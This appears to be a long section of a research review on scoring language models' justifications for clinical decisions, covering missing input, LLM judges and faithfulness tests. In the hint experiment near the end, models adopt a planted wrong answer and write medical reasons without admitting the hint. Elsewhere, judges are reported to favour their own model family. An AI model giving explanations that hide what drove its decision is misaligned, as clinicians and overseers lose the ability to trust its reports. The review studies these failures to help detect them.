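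## Does a low score mean the model cannot reason?

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model reasons badly. A model may leave out another source of infection because nobody gave it the note that mentions one. Suppose that a justification for the central-line patient says "The central line went in on 7 March", and a rater marks the date as wrong. The fault could lie in four places:

| Source of the fault | What could have happened |
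|---|---|
| The model | It received a note dating the line to 3 March but still wrote 7 March |
| The input | The extract began on 7 March, so the line first appears in a note from that day |
| The chart | A nurse recorded the wrong date |
| The rater | The line did go in on 7 March, but the rater looked up an earlier line that staff had since removed |

The sentence and the score are the same each time, so the rater can't tell these apart by reading the justification.

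### The central-line infection study

Rodriguez-Nava and colleagues tested whether missing input explained GPT-4's errors. They took 20 consecutive patients with a central-line infection and 20 randomly selected patients in whom infection preventionists had ruled one out. GPT-4 could accept only a limited amount of text, so for each patient the team pasted in the blood culture results that had triggered the review and the last two progress notes from the days around the culture. The preventionists had the whole chart, and most reported reading more than five documents per case.

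GPT-4 found 16 of the 20 infections (80% sensitivity) but correctly ruled out only 7 of the other 20 patients (35% specificity). That makes 17 disagreements, of which 13 were false alarms and 4 were missed infections. In 11 of them, the text lacked a fact that the preventionists had used:

| Missing fact | False alarms | Missed infections |
|---|---|---|
| The infection was present on admission | 4 | 0 |
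| Another culture pointed to a different source | 4 | 0 |
| The status of the line, or signs such as fever | 1 | 2 |

When the team supplied the missing facts, GPT-4 corrected 10 of the 11 decisions. Sensitivity rose to 90% (18 of 20) and specificity to 75% (15 of 20). Most of the disagreements therefore disappeared without any change to the model. The study scored only decisions, but the original justifications would probably also have scored badly against the full chart. Whether an infection was present on admission affects timeline accuracy, and a second culture is one of the most relevant facts a justification could cite.

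The 75% specificity may be too high. The team reports new answers only for cases GPT-4 had got wrong, and the extra text could have turned some of its 23 correct decisions into errors. The investigators also knew which fact decided each case, so adding that fact drew attention to it. With only 20 patients, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

Missing input only partly excuses a low score. A careful reviewer given two progress notes would point out that they don't show whether the infection was present on admission. A rubric can score justifications that mention this gap higher than those that don't.

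### The errors that remained

Seven errors were left. One was a false alarm that GPT-4 did not correct when it received the missing information. The other six were:

- four false alarms in which it treated a skin commensal, or an organism that can enter the blood through a damaged gut lining, as an ordinary pathogen;
- one missed infection in which it treated a possible pathogen as a skin commensal;
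- one missed infection in which it blamed the patient's pancreatitis for the bacteria in the blood.

The first five depend on how CDC's rules classify an organism, and the text limit had also kept the team from giving GPT-4 those rules. For example, the model classified *Brachybacterium* as a skin commensal, but CDC doesn't list it as one. A person without the list could make the same mistake. The pancreatitis case looks more like a failure of judgement, but it is only one case, and experts also find it hard to decide where an infection started.

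Alzyood and colleagues avoided both problems. Their 70 invented cases contained all the necessary information, and they uploaded CDC's definitions before testing GPT-5.1 Thinking. The model made 15 errors with the plain prompt, 8 with the stepwise prompt and 3 with the prompt that made it check each rule. It had the definitions every time, so the improvement came from how the prompt made it use them. The strictest prompt removed every error about dates and numerical thresholds.

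The three remaining errors were all false alarms, and at least two involved rules for excluding a case. In one, the patient had *Klebsiella pneumoniae* in the blood, and abdominal pain and scans pointed to an infection in the abdomen. The model attributed the bloodstream infection to the central line under all three prompts. This is better evidence of a reasoning failure than anything in the GPT-4 study, because the model had both the facts and the rule. But the team ran each prompt only once per case, and these tidy cases don't show how often such errors would occur with real charts.

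### The surgical-site infection pilot

The Stanford tool for surgical-site infections missed none, so all its errors were false alarms. Miranti and colleagues reviewed 50 of the 1,576 and found three main patterns:

- The model treated harmless collections of fluid after surgery as infections.
- It treated "discharge" or "output" as a sign of infection, even when the note described the fluid as bloody or serous (thin and watery).
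- It counted infections that were already there and were the reason for the operation.

Missing input explains these errors less well. If a note describes the fluid as serous, the model has that fact but has misinterpreted it. The third pattern is a timeline error, and notes about an operation usually state why it was performed.

However, the tool read only notes, without the laboratory results or scans that could have helped it distinguish harmless fluid from an abscess. The team didn't repeat the test with these data or report how many of the 50 errors fitted each pattern, so nobody can say how many false alarms the missing data caused. A stronger model than gpt-4o-mini might also have read the same notes correctly.

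### How the choice of text changes the result

Qu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *PrecLLM*, kept the model the same and changed the text it received. They asked Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, whether patients' notes showed metastasis, meaning that a cancer had spread. On a sample from a public database of hospital records, the share of true cases it found was:

| Text given to Gemma-7B | Sensitivity |
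|---|---|
| Full notes | 7% |
| Sentences closest in meaning to the topic | 68% |
| Sentences with a keyword such as "metastatic", plus the sentences before and after | 85% |

Gemma could usually recognise metastasis in a short passage but rarely found it in full notes. The much larger Llama 3 70B found 82% of cases from full notes, so Gemma has a weakness in finding facts in long text. A hospital can largely fix this by selecting the relevant passages before giving them to the model.

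Across the whole database, keyword selection raised sensitivity from 6% to 87%, but specificity fell from 99% to 70% among patients whose notes contained a keyword. The reference standard was billing codes, which can be wrong. The model returned only "yes", "no" or "unknown", so the study can't show how keyword selection would have changed its justifications.

Qu and colleagues also tested time windows, using records of patients with head and neck cancer. Notes from a 20-day window around the diagnosis worked about as well as notes from 30 or 40 days. But they centred the window on the date of the diagnosis code, which a hospital wouldn't know when looking for new cases. A short window can also exclude the fact that decides the case. For the central-line patient, an extract starting on 5 March would omit the line's placement on 3 March.

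The best way to select passages from a patient's chart depends on the model and the task. Cheligeer, Southern and colleagues (2025), in *Utilizing large language models for detecting hospital-acquired conditions*, searched 10,066 patients' charts for blood clots in the lungs caused by hospital care. One model, Phi-3, found half of the 40 cases when the team selected passages by keyword and all 40 when it selected them by meaning, but selecting by meaning also led to more false alarms. Both methods sometimes split passages that belonged together.

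That study also found errors from the other sources. Some models misread a past clot in the leg as evidence of a current one in the lungs. In other cases, doctors had treated a suspected clot, but the chart contained no test to confirm it. The nurses who reviewed the charts counted these cases as negative, but even a better model could not have established whether the patient had a clot.

### When the expert's answer is wrong

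Nordman, Najjuuko and colleagues (2026), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, traced every disagreement in a study of urinary infections linked to catheters. GPT-4o looked for symptoms in selected passages of the notes, and a program combined them with other data and applied CDC's rule. The system disagreed with the hospital's infection preventionists on 70 of 919 cases:

| Cause | False alarms (41) | Missed infections (29) |
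|---|---|---|
| The preventionists' classification did not fit CDC's rule | 32 | 8 |
| The symptom was not in the text supplied | 0 | 15 |
| The system did not use the exact time of catheter removal | 0 | 6 |
| The model linked a symptom to the wrong cause | 7 | 0 |
| Other | 2 | 0 |

Only 7 of the 70 were clearly misreadings by the model, such as treating back pain from a broken vertebra as a symptom of infection. More than half were errors in the reference standard. Correcting the reference standard raised sensitivity from 90.0% to 93.3% and specificity from 93.5% to 98.5%.

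Reviewing only the disagreements favours the model, though, because the review can show that apparent errors were correct answers but can't reveal mistakes that the model and the staff both made. A fairer check would also include some cases on which they agreed. *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* describes another safeguard, in which the team re-examined GPT-5.2's disagreements with the experts but left the main results unchanged.

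The share of disagreements in which the model is right also varies. It was about a third in *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring*, a study of a score that summarises a patient's other illnesses. Most disagreements in that study came from applying the scoring rules incorrectly or incompletely.

### Tracing a low score to its cause

These studies suggest a procedure that a hospital could use on a sample of low-scoring justifications. It should change one thing at a time:

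| Test | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A second rater checks the score against the chart | The score was wrong | Rater or reference standard |
| Rerun with a complete, correctly dated extract | The score rises | Missing or badly selected text |
| | A clinician can't find the fact either | Chart |
| | The score stays low | Model, prompt or rubric |
| State the criteria and require a check of each one | The score rises | Prompt, or the model didn't know the rule |
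| | The score stays low | Model, or a rule that needs judgement |
| Change one date so that the decision should change | The decision changes correctly | The model can use that date |
| | The justification gives the old date | The model misread the date |
| | The justification gives the new date, but the decision stays the same | The model didn't apply the rule to the date |
| Experts score doctors' justifications on the same rubric | Doctors also score low | Chart, task or rubric |
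| | Doctors score clearly higher | Model or prompt |

A second rater should score the justification without knowing the first score, and the comparison should cover individual errors as well as totals. In *CliniCIRCA*, a language model judge found almost as many timeline errors as the human reviewers did, but the humans had not marked 200 of its 602.

Whoever prepares the extract should include ordinary surrounding text so that the deciding fact doesn't stand out. The hospital should also rerun the original extract, because a model may change its answer without any new information. It should rerun some cases whose justifications scored well too.

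*CLIR-Bench* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a more detailed version of this test for multiple-choice questions about intensive care measurements. It compared a model's accuracy when given the full record, only the measurements needed for the answer, the record without those measurements, and the question alone. A model that does well with the needed measurements but badly with the full record has trouble finding those measurements. A model that does as well with the question alone as with the full record isn't using the record.

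Most of the models in this part of the study improved little even when they received only the needed measurements. Selecting text better would not have been enough for those models. They were mostly small or specialised, and many scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the result may not apply to the strongest models.

Uploading a rulebook may not be enough, since GPT-5.1 Thinking still made errors with one. The prompt should list the criteria for the decision and require an answer for each. If this corrects the decision but the justification still has the wrong dates, the hospital has found that the decision and the dates are separate problems.

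For the central-line patient, the hospital could change the line's placement date from 3 March to each later day up to 8 March, while keeping the positive culture on 8 March. The line is eligible from its third day, so the decision should be "criteria met" for placement on 3, 4, 5 or 6 March and "criteria not met" for 7 or 8 March. If the decision changes a day early or late, the model is probably miscounting. If it changes back and forth, the model isn't applying the rule reliably. Changing an irrelevant date, such as that of last autumn's cough, should have no effect.

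When a test moves a date in a chart, every related mention has to move too, including the X-ray that confirmed the line's position and any nursing note that says "line day 4". Otherwise the chart is inconsistent, and a wrong answer may result from a flaw in the test. *Time as Structure* (2026), a study of legal deadlines, had this problem. When the team moved the linked dates together, the accuracy of one model that answered directly rose from 59.0% to 64.6%.

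The corrected test moved the key date through 61 consecutive days in each of seven cases, and the right answer changed once per case, or seven times in total. A Gemma model changed its answer 68 times and a Llama model 117 times. In another setup, a Gemma model extracted the date and a program applied the rule. This combination was 98% accurate when the extracted date was right and 54% accurate, about the same as guessing, when it was wrong. A hospital could separate the two steps in the same way to find out whether its model is misreading dates or misapplying the rule. Even a model that passes may give an unfaithful justification, meaning one that doesn't describe how it reached its decision.

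When doctors' justifications are scored for comparison with the model's, the doctors should receive the same extract, instructions and word limit as the model, and the raters shouldn't know who wrote what. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of AI support for diagnosis, blinded its raters well. Physicians scored clinicians' and the AI's answers on the same 19-point scale, with the source hidden.

People's scores on the same task show what score is realistic for a model. IVTeam's *Artificial intelligence to identify CLABSI* reproduces the abstract of a 2025 study by Morgan and colleagues, in which staff at 11 hospitals reviewed past cases of possible central-line infection. Experts who repeated the review were right in 88.2% of cases, and AI alone was right in 90.0%. The study measured decisions, but comparing people's justifications with a model's would help too. If a model averages 3 out of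 5 for timeline accuracy and doctors with the same extract average 3.2, replacing the model is unlikely to help much until the hospital improves the extract, the chart or the rubric.

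## Can a language model do the scoring?

Clinicians rarely have time to read justifications in bulk. The junior physicians who tested PDSQI-9 typically took 11 minutes per summary, and at that pace one person would need about 23 working days to score 1,000 texts. Many teams therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) paid clinicians in Rwanda $9.17 per response evaluated, while the most expensive LLM judge they tested cost about 12 cents.

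LLM judges are useful for narrow checks against a text the developer supplies. They are much less reliable at noticing what a justification leaves out, and high overall agreement can hide this.

### Setting up a judge

Besides the rubric and the justification, a judge needs the chart and, for guideline adherence, the guideline. Without them, it can only score how plausible the text looks. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues asked three judges to score whether readers could trace the claims in answers about rare diseases to published sources. Answers from GPT-4.1 alone contained no usable citations, but the judges gave them 4.34 out of 5, close to the 4.59 they gave a system that cited real papers. When the judges also received a report on which citations existed and what they were about, the score for GPT-4.1 alone fell to 1.38, while the other system scored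 4.65.

Developers often add scored examples to the prompt. Williams and colleagues gave each judge the full rubric, four examples with human scores, and an instruction not to favour longer answers. Examples may work better than long definitions. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues tested six open models as judges of German hospital texts (*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, 2026). Adding detailed rules for each criterion made all six less accurate at scoring from 1 to 5, whereas adding scored examples significantly improved three of them. But the rules helped four of the six detect more errors in letters to patients, so whether a prompt works may depend on the scoring task.

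The next step is to calibrate the judge by comparing its scores with experts' scores on a sample and revising the prompt before relying on the judge. It also helps to choose a judge from a different developer than the model it scores. In *CliniCIRCA*, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 11 models on building timelines and ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first, with 4.94 out of 5 against 4.93 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A measure that did not use the judge also favoured Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the ranking may have been right. But Williams and colleagues found that a Gemini judge tended to give higher scores to answers from its own model family, and a bias like that could easily produce a gap of 0.01.

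### Agreement on each quality

Judges agree with clinicians more on some qualities than on others. No study here scored exactly the four qualities, so the closest measures stand in for them. For logical consistency, the closest measure is the coherence score in *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which tests models that write case reports on rare diseases. For guideline adherence, it is the figure for CPGBench's judge. For timeline accuracy, it is the temporal precision score from Ahmed and colleagues. They also scored completeness, as did *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of answers to questions about eye conditions. Completeness covers the half of relevance that concerns missing facts.

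| Quality | What the raters scored | Judge and clinicians | Clinicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | Coherence of case reports | 0.76 (weighted kappa) | Not given |
| Guideline adherence | Whether a reply includes the recommended action | 0.70 (kappa) | 0.81 |
| Timeline accuracy | Specific time windows in answers on rare diseases | 0.34 to 0.39 (correlation) | 0.60 |
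| Relevance | Completeness of answers on rare diseases | 0.12 (correlation) | 0.34 |
| Relevance | Completeness of answers on eye conditions | 0.44 (kappa) | 0.57 |

The rows use different statistics and tasks, so small gaps between them are not meaningful, and the coherence figure is based on only 30 assessments. But the pattern is similar to that in *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, which found that they agreed more closely with clinicians on internal consistency and factual support than on empathy or harm.

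Ahmed and colleagues explain their two figures by what a reader can see in the text. A judge needs no clinical expertise to see that "loss of walking at 9 to 13 years" is specific, but completeness depends on what a specialist thinks the answer should contain. On this account, judges can tell whether dates are present but not whether they are right or sufficient.

The citation experiment supports this explanation, since the judges there also rewarded text that merely looked well sourced. But the team didn't plant wrong dates to see whether the judges would notice, so the correlations of 0.34 to 0.39 don't measure how well judges check dates against a chart. The correlations also depend on the clinicians. With a different pair of neurologists, they were 0.49 for temporal precision and 0.32 for completeness. Two of the three judges, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were small, older models,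 and a current model might do better.

### Equal totals, different errors

*CliniCIRCA* tests more directly whether a judge catches wrong dates. Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract 15,891 events from 52 hospital discharge summaries and give each a date or a label such as "before admission". The judge and human reviewers guided by clinicians both checked every event. The reviewers found 608 timeline errors and the judge found 602.

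Only about 400 of the errors were the same, so agreement was weaker than these totals suggest. The judge missed 169 of the 175 errors in which the model had tied a background fact, usually a medicine that the patient already took at home, to the admission. In a justification, this mistake could make a long-standing drug look like one that the hospital had just started. Of the 200 errors that only the judge reported, 136 concerned date ranges or vague dates, where it is less clear what counts as an error.

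The rubric may partly explain this, because its definition of "before admission" lists medical history and demographics but not home medicines. It can't be the full explanation, because the judge also missed at least 18 of the 24 errors about demographics, which the definition does list.

A high agreement statistic, like a total score, can hide a judge's failure to detect errors. For timeline errors, Zhang and colleagues report a Gwet's AC1 of 0.97 but a kappa of 0.62. AC1 is high mainly because most events were correct and both the judge and the reviewers marked them as correct. A judge that never reported a timeline error would have agreed with the reviewers on about 96% of events. Developers should therefore compare the judge's errors with the reviewers' one by one and group them by type.

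The judge was less accurate when it scored written summaries of these timelines. The reviewers upheld only 39 of the 262 errors it flagged. It still ranked the summaries by number of errors much as the reviewers did (a rank correlation of 0.77), so Zhang and colleagues suggest using it to decide which summaries need attention first. However, the reviewers counted only errors that the judge had flagged, so some correlation was inevitable, and the comparison doesn't measure how many errors the judge missed.

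### Missing facts

Omissions may be harder for a judge to detect than wrong dates, because they leave no text to check. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how much this matters for notes on medical consultations. They checked each note against the transcript and repaired it, then made copies with one error each. They removed a fact from 293 copies and added or altered one in 202.

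The eight versions of the judge differed in whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether it asked for a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether the judge answered once or eight times. When the error was an addition or alteration, the judges scored the flawed copy below the original 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When it was an omission, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

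In practice a judge sees only one note, with no perfect copy to compare it with. The version that caught the most omissions found 42.3% of them but also flagged 32.1% of the good notes. The team's production judge caught 16.4% and flagged 12.1% of the good notes. Rewording the prompt, taking several votes and using software to optimise the prompt all failed to make detection usable.

Replacing the question "Is anything missing?" with a list of specific questions worked better:

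1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades how serious it would be to omit each of the others.
3. The judge checks whether each fact is in the note.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

This method caught 24.6% of the omissions and flagged 2.7% of the good notes. A cheaper method used a single prompt that told the judge to list and check the facts and let it reason. It caught 36.9% of the omissions and flagged 6.2% of the good notes, at about 5 cents a note. Neither method worked when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note.

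The last step of the longer method, flagging any missing critical fact, caught 20.6% of omissions on a smaller set of notes. When Fox and colleagues instead averaged the same answers into a coverage score, with the same rate of false alarms, they caught only 7.6%, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average.

Even the better detection rate leaves many omissions behind. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 justifications leave out an important fact and the judge performs as the single prompt did:

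| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fact missing (200) | 74 | 126 |
| Nothing missing (800) | 50 | 750 |

About 60% of the flags would be right, so reading the flagged justifications would be a good use of a clinician's time. But 126 (14%) of the 876 justifications the judge passed would still lack an important fact.

Stronger judges may do better than the one used in the main tests, an OpenAI model with its reasoning turned off. When Fox and colleagues repeated two of the eight designs with a Gemini model, one design caught about 20% of omissions with few false alarms, though both were still much better at detecting added or altered content. In an earlier study that the team cites, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients also missed many omissions, catching only about a quarter to a third.

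The remedy should work for justifications if the list of facts comes from the rule instead of from everything in the chart. A consultation note should record most of the important facts, but a justification should select the few that bear on the decision. For a central-line infection, the list would contain only the four facts that matter under the surveillance rule, so the judge would answer four questions instead of 38. Fox and colleagues didn't test justifications, so a hospital would have to measure the detection rate itself.

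### The Rwandan comparison

Williams and colleagues seem to have found the opposite pattern. Five judges and six Rwandan clinicians scored answers to community health workers' questions on 11 criteria. All the judges except GPT-5 were too lenient about irrelevant content but did not show the same leniency about omissions.

Williams and colleagues counted a judge as equivalent to clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was very likely within 0.2 points of theirs. A judge could meet that standard for omissions without identifying which answers had them, for example by giving every answer a middling score. Fox and colleagues instead tested whether the score fell when a particular fact disappeared, which is closer to what a hospital needs to know.

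Claude Opus 4.1, the best judge, was equivalent to the clinicians on 4 of the 11 criteria by the Rwandan standard. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on 8, and GPT-5 was too harsh on 8. Agreement on individual answers was also low, with an average kappa of 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, compared with 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two judges. The clinicians' figure may be inflated, because pairs of them discussed any scores that differed by more than a point. The higher agreement among judges shows that models can agree with each other on a view that clinicians don't hold.

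Adding more judges can cancel out random errors but not a bias that the judges share, which limits what developers can gain from a panel. The best weighted panel in the Rwandan study matched the clinicians on five criteria, only one more than Claude alone, and Pakull and colleagues found no clear benefit from a panel. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges approved of how answers handled uncertainty more often than the stricter of two independent clinicians did. The gap was smaller with the more lenient clinician, so part of it reflects disagreement about the standard.

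### Favourable results with PDSQI-9

LLM judges have done much better with PDSQI-9, an instrument for scoring summaries of patients' notes. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* describes a 2025 study by Croxford and colleagues in which the best judge reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with human raters. Adding the judge to the human raters, or replacing one of them with it, did not significantly change the instrument's reliability. Pakull and colleagues also report that the median difference between the judge's scores and the humans' was zero.

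PDSQI-9 has unusually specific anchors, and the text to check against is available, both of which probably help a language model with the scoring. A clear task also helped in the study that describes this result, which had its own judge sort answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories. That judge agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85.

However, 0.818 is a pooled figure, so it can't show how well the judge scores synthesis, on which the physicians often disagreed. *AI Consilium* recommends validating a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, which would address this.

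Without that check, a model's scores can differ widely from the experts'. When Pakull and colleagues replaced the expert panel with one of the better judges, 57.2% of the scores changed. Most of the errors on a given criterion were in the same direction. On summaries of clinical reports, the judge rated brevity 1.31 points too high on average and accuracy 0.66 points too high, but thoroughness 0.48 points too low. A developer who relied on those scores might make summaries longer when the experts already thought they were too long. In the tests of 1-to-5 scoring, the judges also differed most from the experts where the experts agreed with one another, so the gaps weren't confined to borderline cases.

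### Checking one claim at a time

A judge can also check each claim instead of scoring the whole text. VeriFact, a system from Chung and colleagues at Stanford, splits a text into separate statements, searches the patient's record for passages related to each one, and asks a language model whether the record supports the statement. Pakull and colleagues report 93.2% agreement between VeriFact and clinicians, compared with 88.5% for the highest agreement among clinicians.

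The result is more useful than a score out of 5. For justification B in the central-line example, it would identify the sentence that dates the line to 7 March and show the note that dates it to 3 March, so a preventionist could confirm the error in seconds.

Like any check of separate claims, this can't detect omissions, so a hospital would still need the list of required facts. The search can also mislead the model. It might find a nursing note from 7 March that says the line is in place, and the model might wrongly treat this as support for the date.

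Results also depend heavily on what counts as support. Ahmed and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare 200 claims with the papers they cited. They report 99% "claim-support agreement" because only two claims contradicted the source. The source directly supported 53% of the claims, and the rest were on the right topic but not stated there. In a clinical justification, a date should not count as supported just because the chart doesn't contradict it.

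### Which qualities to automate

On this evidence, a judge can take over parts of all four qualities but shouldn't have the final say on any of them:

| Quality | What software can do now | What a clinician still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | Look for contradictions; where a written rule decides the case, apply it to the stated facts | Judge steps that depend on medical knowledge |
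| Guideline adherence | Check each criterion against the supplied guideline | Choose the guideline, write the checklist and assess departures |
| Timeline accuracy | Compare stated dates and intervals with the chart | Check background facts, conflicting notes and claims about causes |
| Relevance | Look for each fact on a list of required facts | Write the list and decide whether extra facts matter |

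Logical consistency is the best suited to scoring by a language model, though there is little direct evidence that judges score it well. When a fixed rule decides the case, ordinary code can apply the rule more reliably than a judge, and the model only has to extract the facts. Date checking is also worth automating, but *CliniCIRCA* shows that a judge can miss almost every example of one type. An overall relevance score is the least suitable, because judges tend to miss omissions and to be lenient about padding.

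Before using a judge, a hospital should have at least two clinicians score a sample of its own justifications and compare the results for each quality. It should also plant faults in some justifications, as when testing a rubric, and count how many the judge finds. The second test takes little clinician time because whoever plants the faults already knows where they are. The hospital should repeat both tests whenever it changes the judge's model or prompt.

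Once the judge is in use, clinicians should read a random sample of the justifications it passes as well as those it flags. If they read 60 passed justifications and find no serious fault, up to about 5% of all passed justifications could still have one. To show that the rate is below 1%, they would need to read about 300 without finding a serious fault, which would take some 55 hours at 11 minutes each.

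## What does a high score leave unproved?

In the central-line example, justification A gets full marks for logic, guideline adherence and timeline accuracy. But the model may have reached its decision for other reasons, and reading the justification may not improve a clinician's decision. Testing either possibility requires an experiment, because the justification's text isn't enough to tell.

### Faithfulness

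Rubrics mostly score plausibility (how convincing and correct a justification looks to an expert), not faithfulness (how far it reflects what produced the decision). Suppose a model has learned that a central line plus *Staphylococcus aureus* in the blood usually means "criteria met". It could decide on that basis alone and then write out the correct dates. Every sentence in the justification would be true, even though the model hadn't used the day count to decide. The fault would show only with a patient whose line was on its second day, too early to meet the criteria.

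Jiang and colleagues point out that a checklist assesses what a justification states, not why the model stated it. Testing faithfulness requires changing the model's input and seeing whether the decision changes. They favour treating faithfulness as a matter of degree because a strict pass or fail is unrealistic.

### Removing a cited fact

The simplest test is to remove a fact that the justification cites and ask the question again. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* describes running this test on GPT-4o-mini and five open models. For each of 150 exam questions, the model gave an answer and named the clinical concepts behind it. The team then removed one concept at a time from the question.

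One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and named five concepts. Removing the facial features from the question didn't change its answer, but removing the heart defect did. Three of the five removals changed the answer, for a score of 0.60. The average across all models and questions was 0.233.

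That average is hard to interpret because the models also changed their answers when nothing had been removed. Over ten repeat runs, they gave the same answer 73% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. In the newborn case, two of the three concepts counted as influential were DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. Neither is among the findings in the question as printed, so it's unclear what the team removed.

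This instability may also explain why cited concepts mattered less for correct answers (0.212) than for wrong ones (0.398). The paper suggests that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and add the reasons afterwards. But a model that gives two answers almost equal probability will switch between them more often, whatever the tester removes. Subtracting the rate at which answers change when the same question is repeated unaltered would help to separate these explanations.

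The test can also make a justification look less faithful than it is. A patient with pneumonia may have a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray. Removing any one of them might leave the diagnosis unchanged even if the model used all three. Jiang and colleagues note that removing one step at a time can't distinguish a step the model didn't need from one that the remaining text repeats.

The same problem affects the main clinical test of larger models. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model wrote up to five reasoning steps, and the team blanked out one step at a time and asked the question again. Doing so changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps.

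In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, removing steps lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, so it did slightly more harm than good. They report that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, but this compares rates in groups of very different sizes. ChatGPT-5 had only 8 wrong answers that could be corrected and 92 right ones that could become wrong.

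### Removing several facts at once

The best test on real charts removed facts in groups. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents Cedar, a system built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It reads the first 18 months of a young diabetes patient's records and predicts outcomes at 24 months, such as high blood pressure. With each prediction, it lists the values it relied on and the visit each came from.

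Only 4 of the 70,246 cited values failed to match the chart, but the check allowed an error of up to 0.5, or 5% for larger values. A cited HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of 6.8% would therefore match a true value of 7.2%, even though only the cited value meets the treatment goal of below 7%.

The team then hid facts from the model for 110 predictions and measured how far the predicted probability moved:

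| What the team hid | Average change in probability |
|---|---|
| Everything except the cited facts | 0.05 |
| The most important cited fact | 0.11 |
| The ten most important cited facts | 0.32 |
| Ten facts chosen at random | 0.065 |

Hiding a single cited fact changed the predicted probability by 0.10 or more only 5% to 8% of the time, so testing the facts one at a time would have made these justifications look unfaithful. Hiding ten cited facts together had about five times the effect of hiding ten random facts, which is good evidence that the cited facts influenced the prediction as a group.

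The first row is weaker evidence because Cedar cited about 28 facts per prediction, and a list that long is likely to include whatever mattered. Many of the 28 may have contributed little. In a separate test on the patients with type 2 diabetes, the same model predicted almost as well from the outcome's recent history alone.

A justification can also be unfaithful because it leaves out something that influenced the decision. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) describes hernia cases in which removing irrelevant entries about skin or a rash could shift a model's diagnosis from skin and allergic conditions back towards a hernia. If the rash influenced the diagnosis, a faithful justification would have to mention it. But a relevance rubric would deduct marks for mentioning it, so a model can score higher on relevance by leaving it out.

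### Planting a misleading hint

Another test adds something that should not count as a reason and checks whether the justification admits to using it. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each exam question, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, the results were:

| Model | Chose the hinted answer | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Justification mentioned the hint |
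|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 | Almost never |

A program searched for mentions of the hint, so it may have missed subtle ones. Following the hint is somewhat reasonable, since a user who supplies an answer might be right. The clearer fault is that ChatGPT-5 and Gemini wrote medical reasons for an answer they usually wouldn't have given without the hint. A realistic test would add "the referring doctor suspects a line infection" to a chart and check whether the justification mentions it.

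The test is informative only if the hint changes the decision. In another experiment, the team showed the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B. The pattern barely affected their choices, so it doesn't matter that no justification mentioned it.

### LExT

Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, score plausibility and faithfulness separately and then combine them. Each is an average of several measures:

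| Part | Measure | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Correctness | Compares the explanation's meaning and medical terms with an expert's, and checks that it fits the question |
| | Consistency | Repeats the question five times and rewords it three times, then checks how much the similarity to the expert's explanation varies |
| Faithfulness | Question answering | A larger model writes questions based on the explanation, and the tested model says whether the explanation answers them |
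| | Counterfactual stability | A larger model rewrites the explanation to imply the opposite answer, and the tested model should change its answer |
| | Contextual faithfulness | The tester removes five keywords that the model called essential, first together and then one at a time, and the model should reply that it can't tell |

The combined score is 2PF / (P + F), where P is plausibility and F is faithfulness. This is the same formula as F1, so a high score on one can't fully make up for a low score on the other. The team tested six small models on QPain, a set of cases about pain treatment, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Four of them scored:

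| Model | QPain: P | QPain: F | QPain: LExT | PubMedQA: P | PubMedQA: F | PubMedQA: LExT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| MMed-Llama 3 8B (medical) | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Meditron 7B (medical) | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Separate scores are useful because a model can do well on one measure and badly on another. On QPain, Gemma had the highest plausibility of all six models but scored 0 on contextual faithfulness, because it kept answering after the tester removed the words it had marked as essential.

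The gap between plausibility and faithfulness comes partly from the formulas. Consistency is 1 minus a variance, and the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is always small. If four explanations had a similarity of 0.87 to the expert's and the fifth was gibberish at 0.32, consistency would still be about 0.95. Every model scored at least 0.96 on consistency, which makes up half of the plausibility score.

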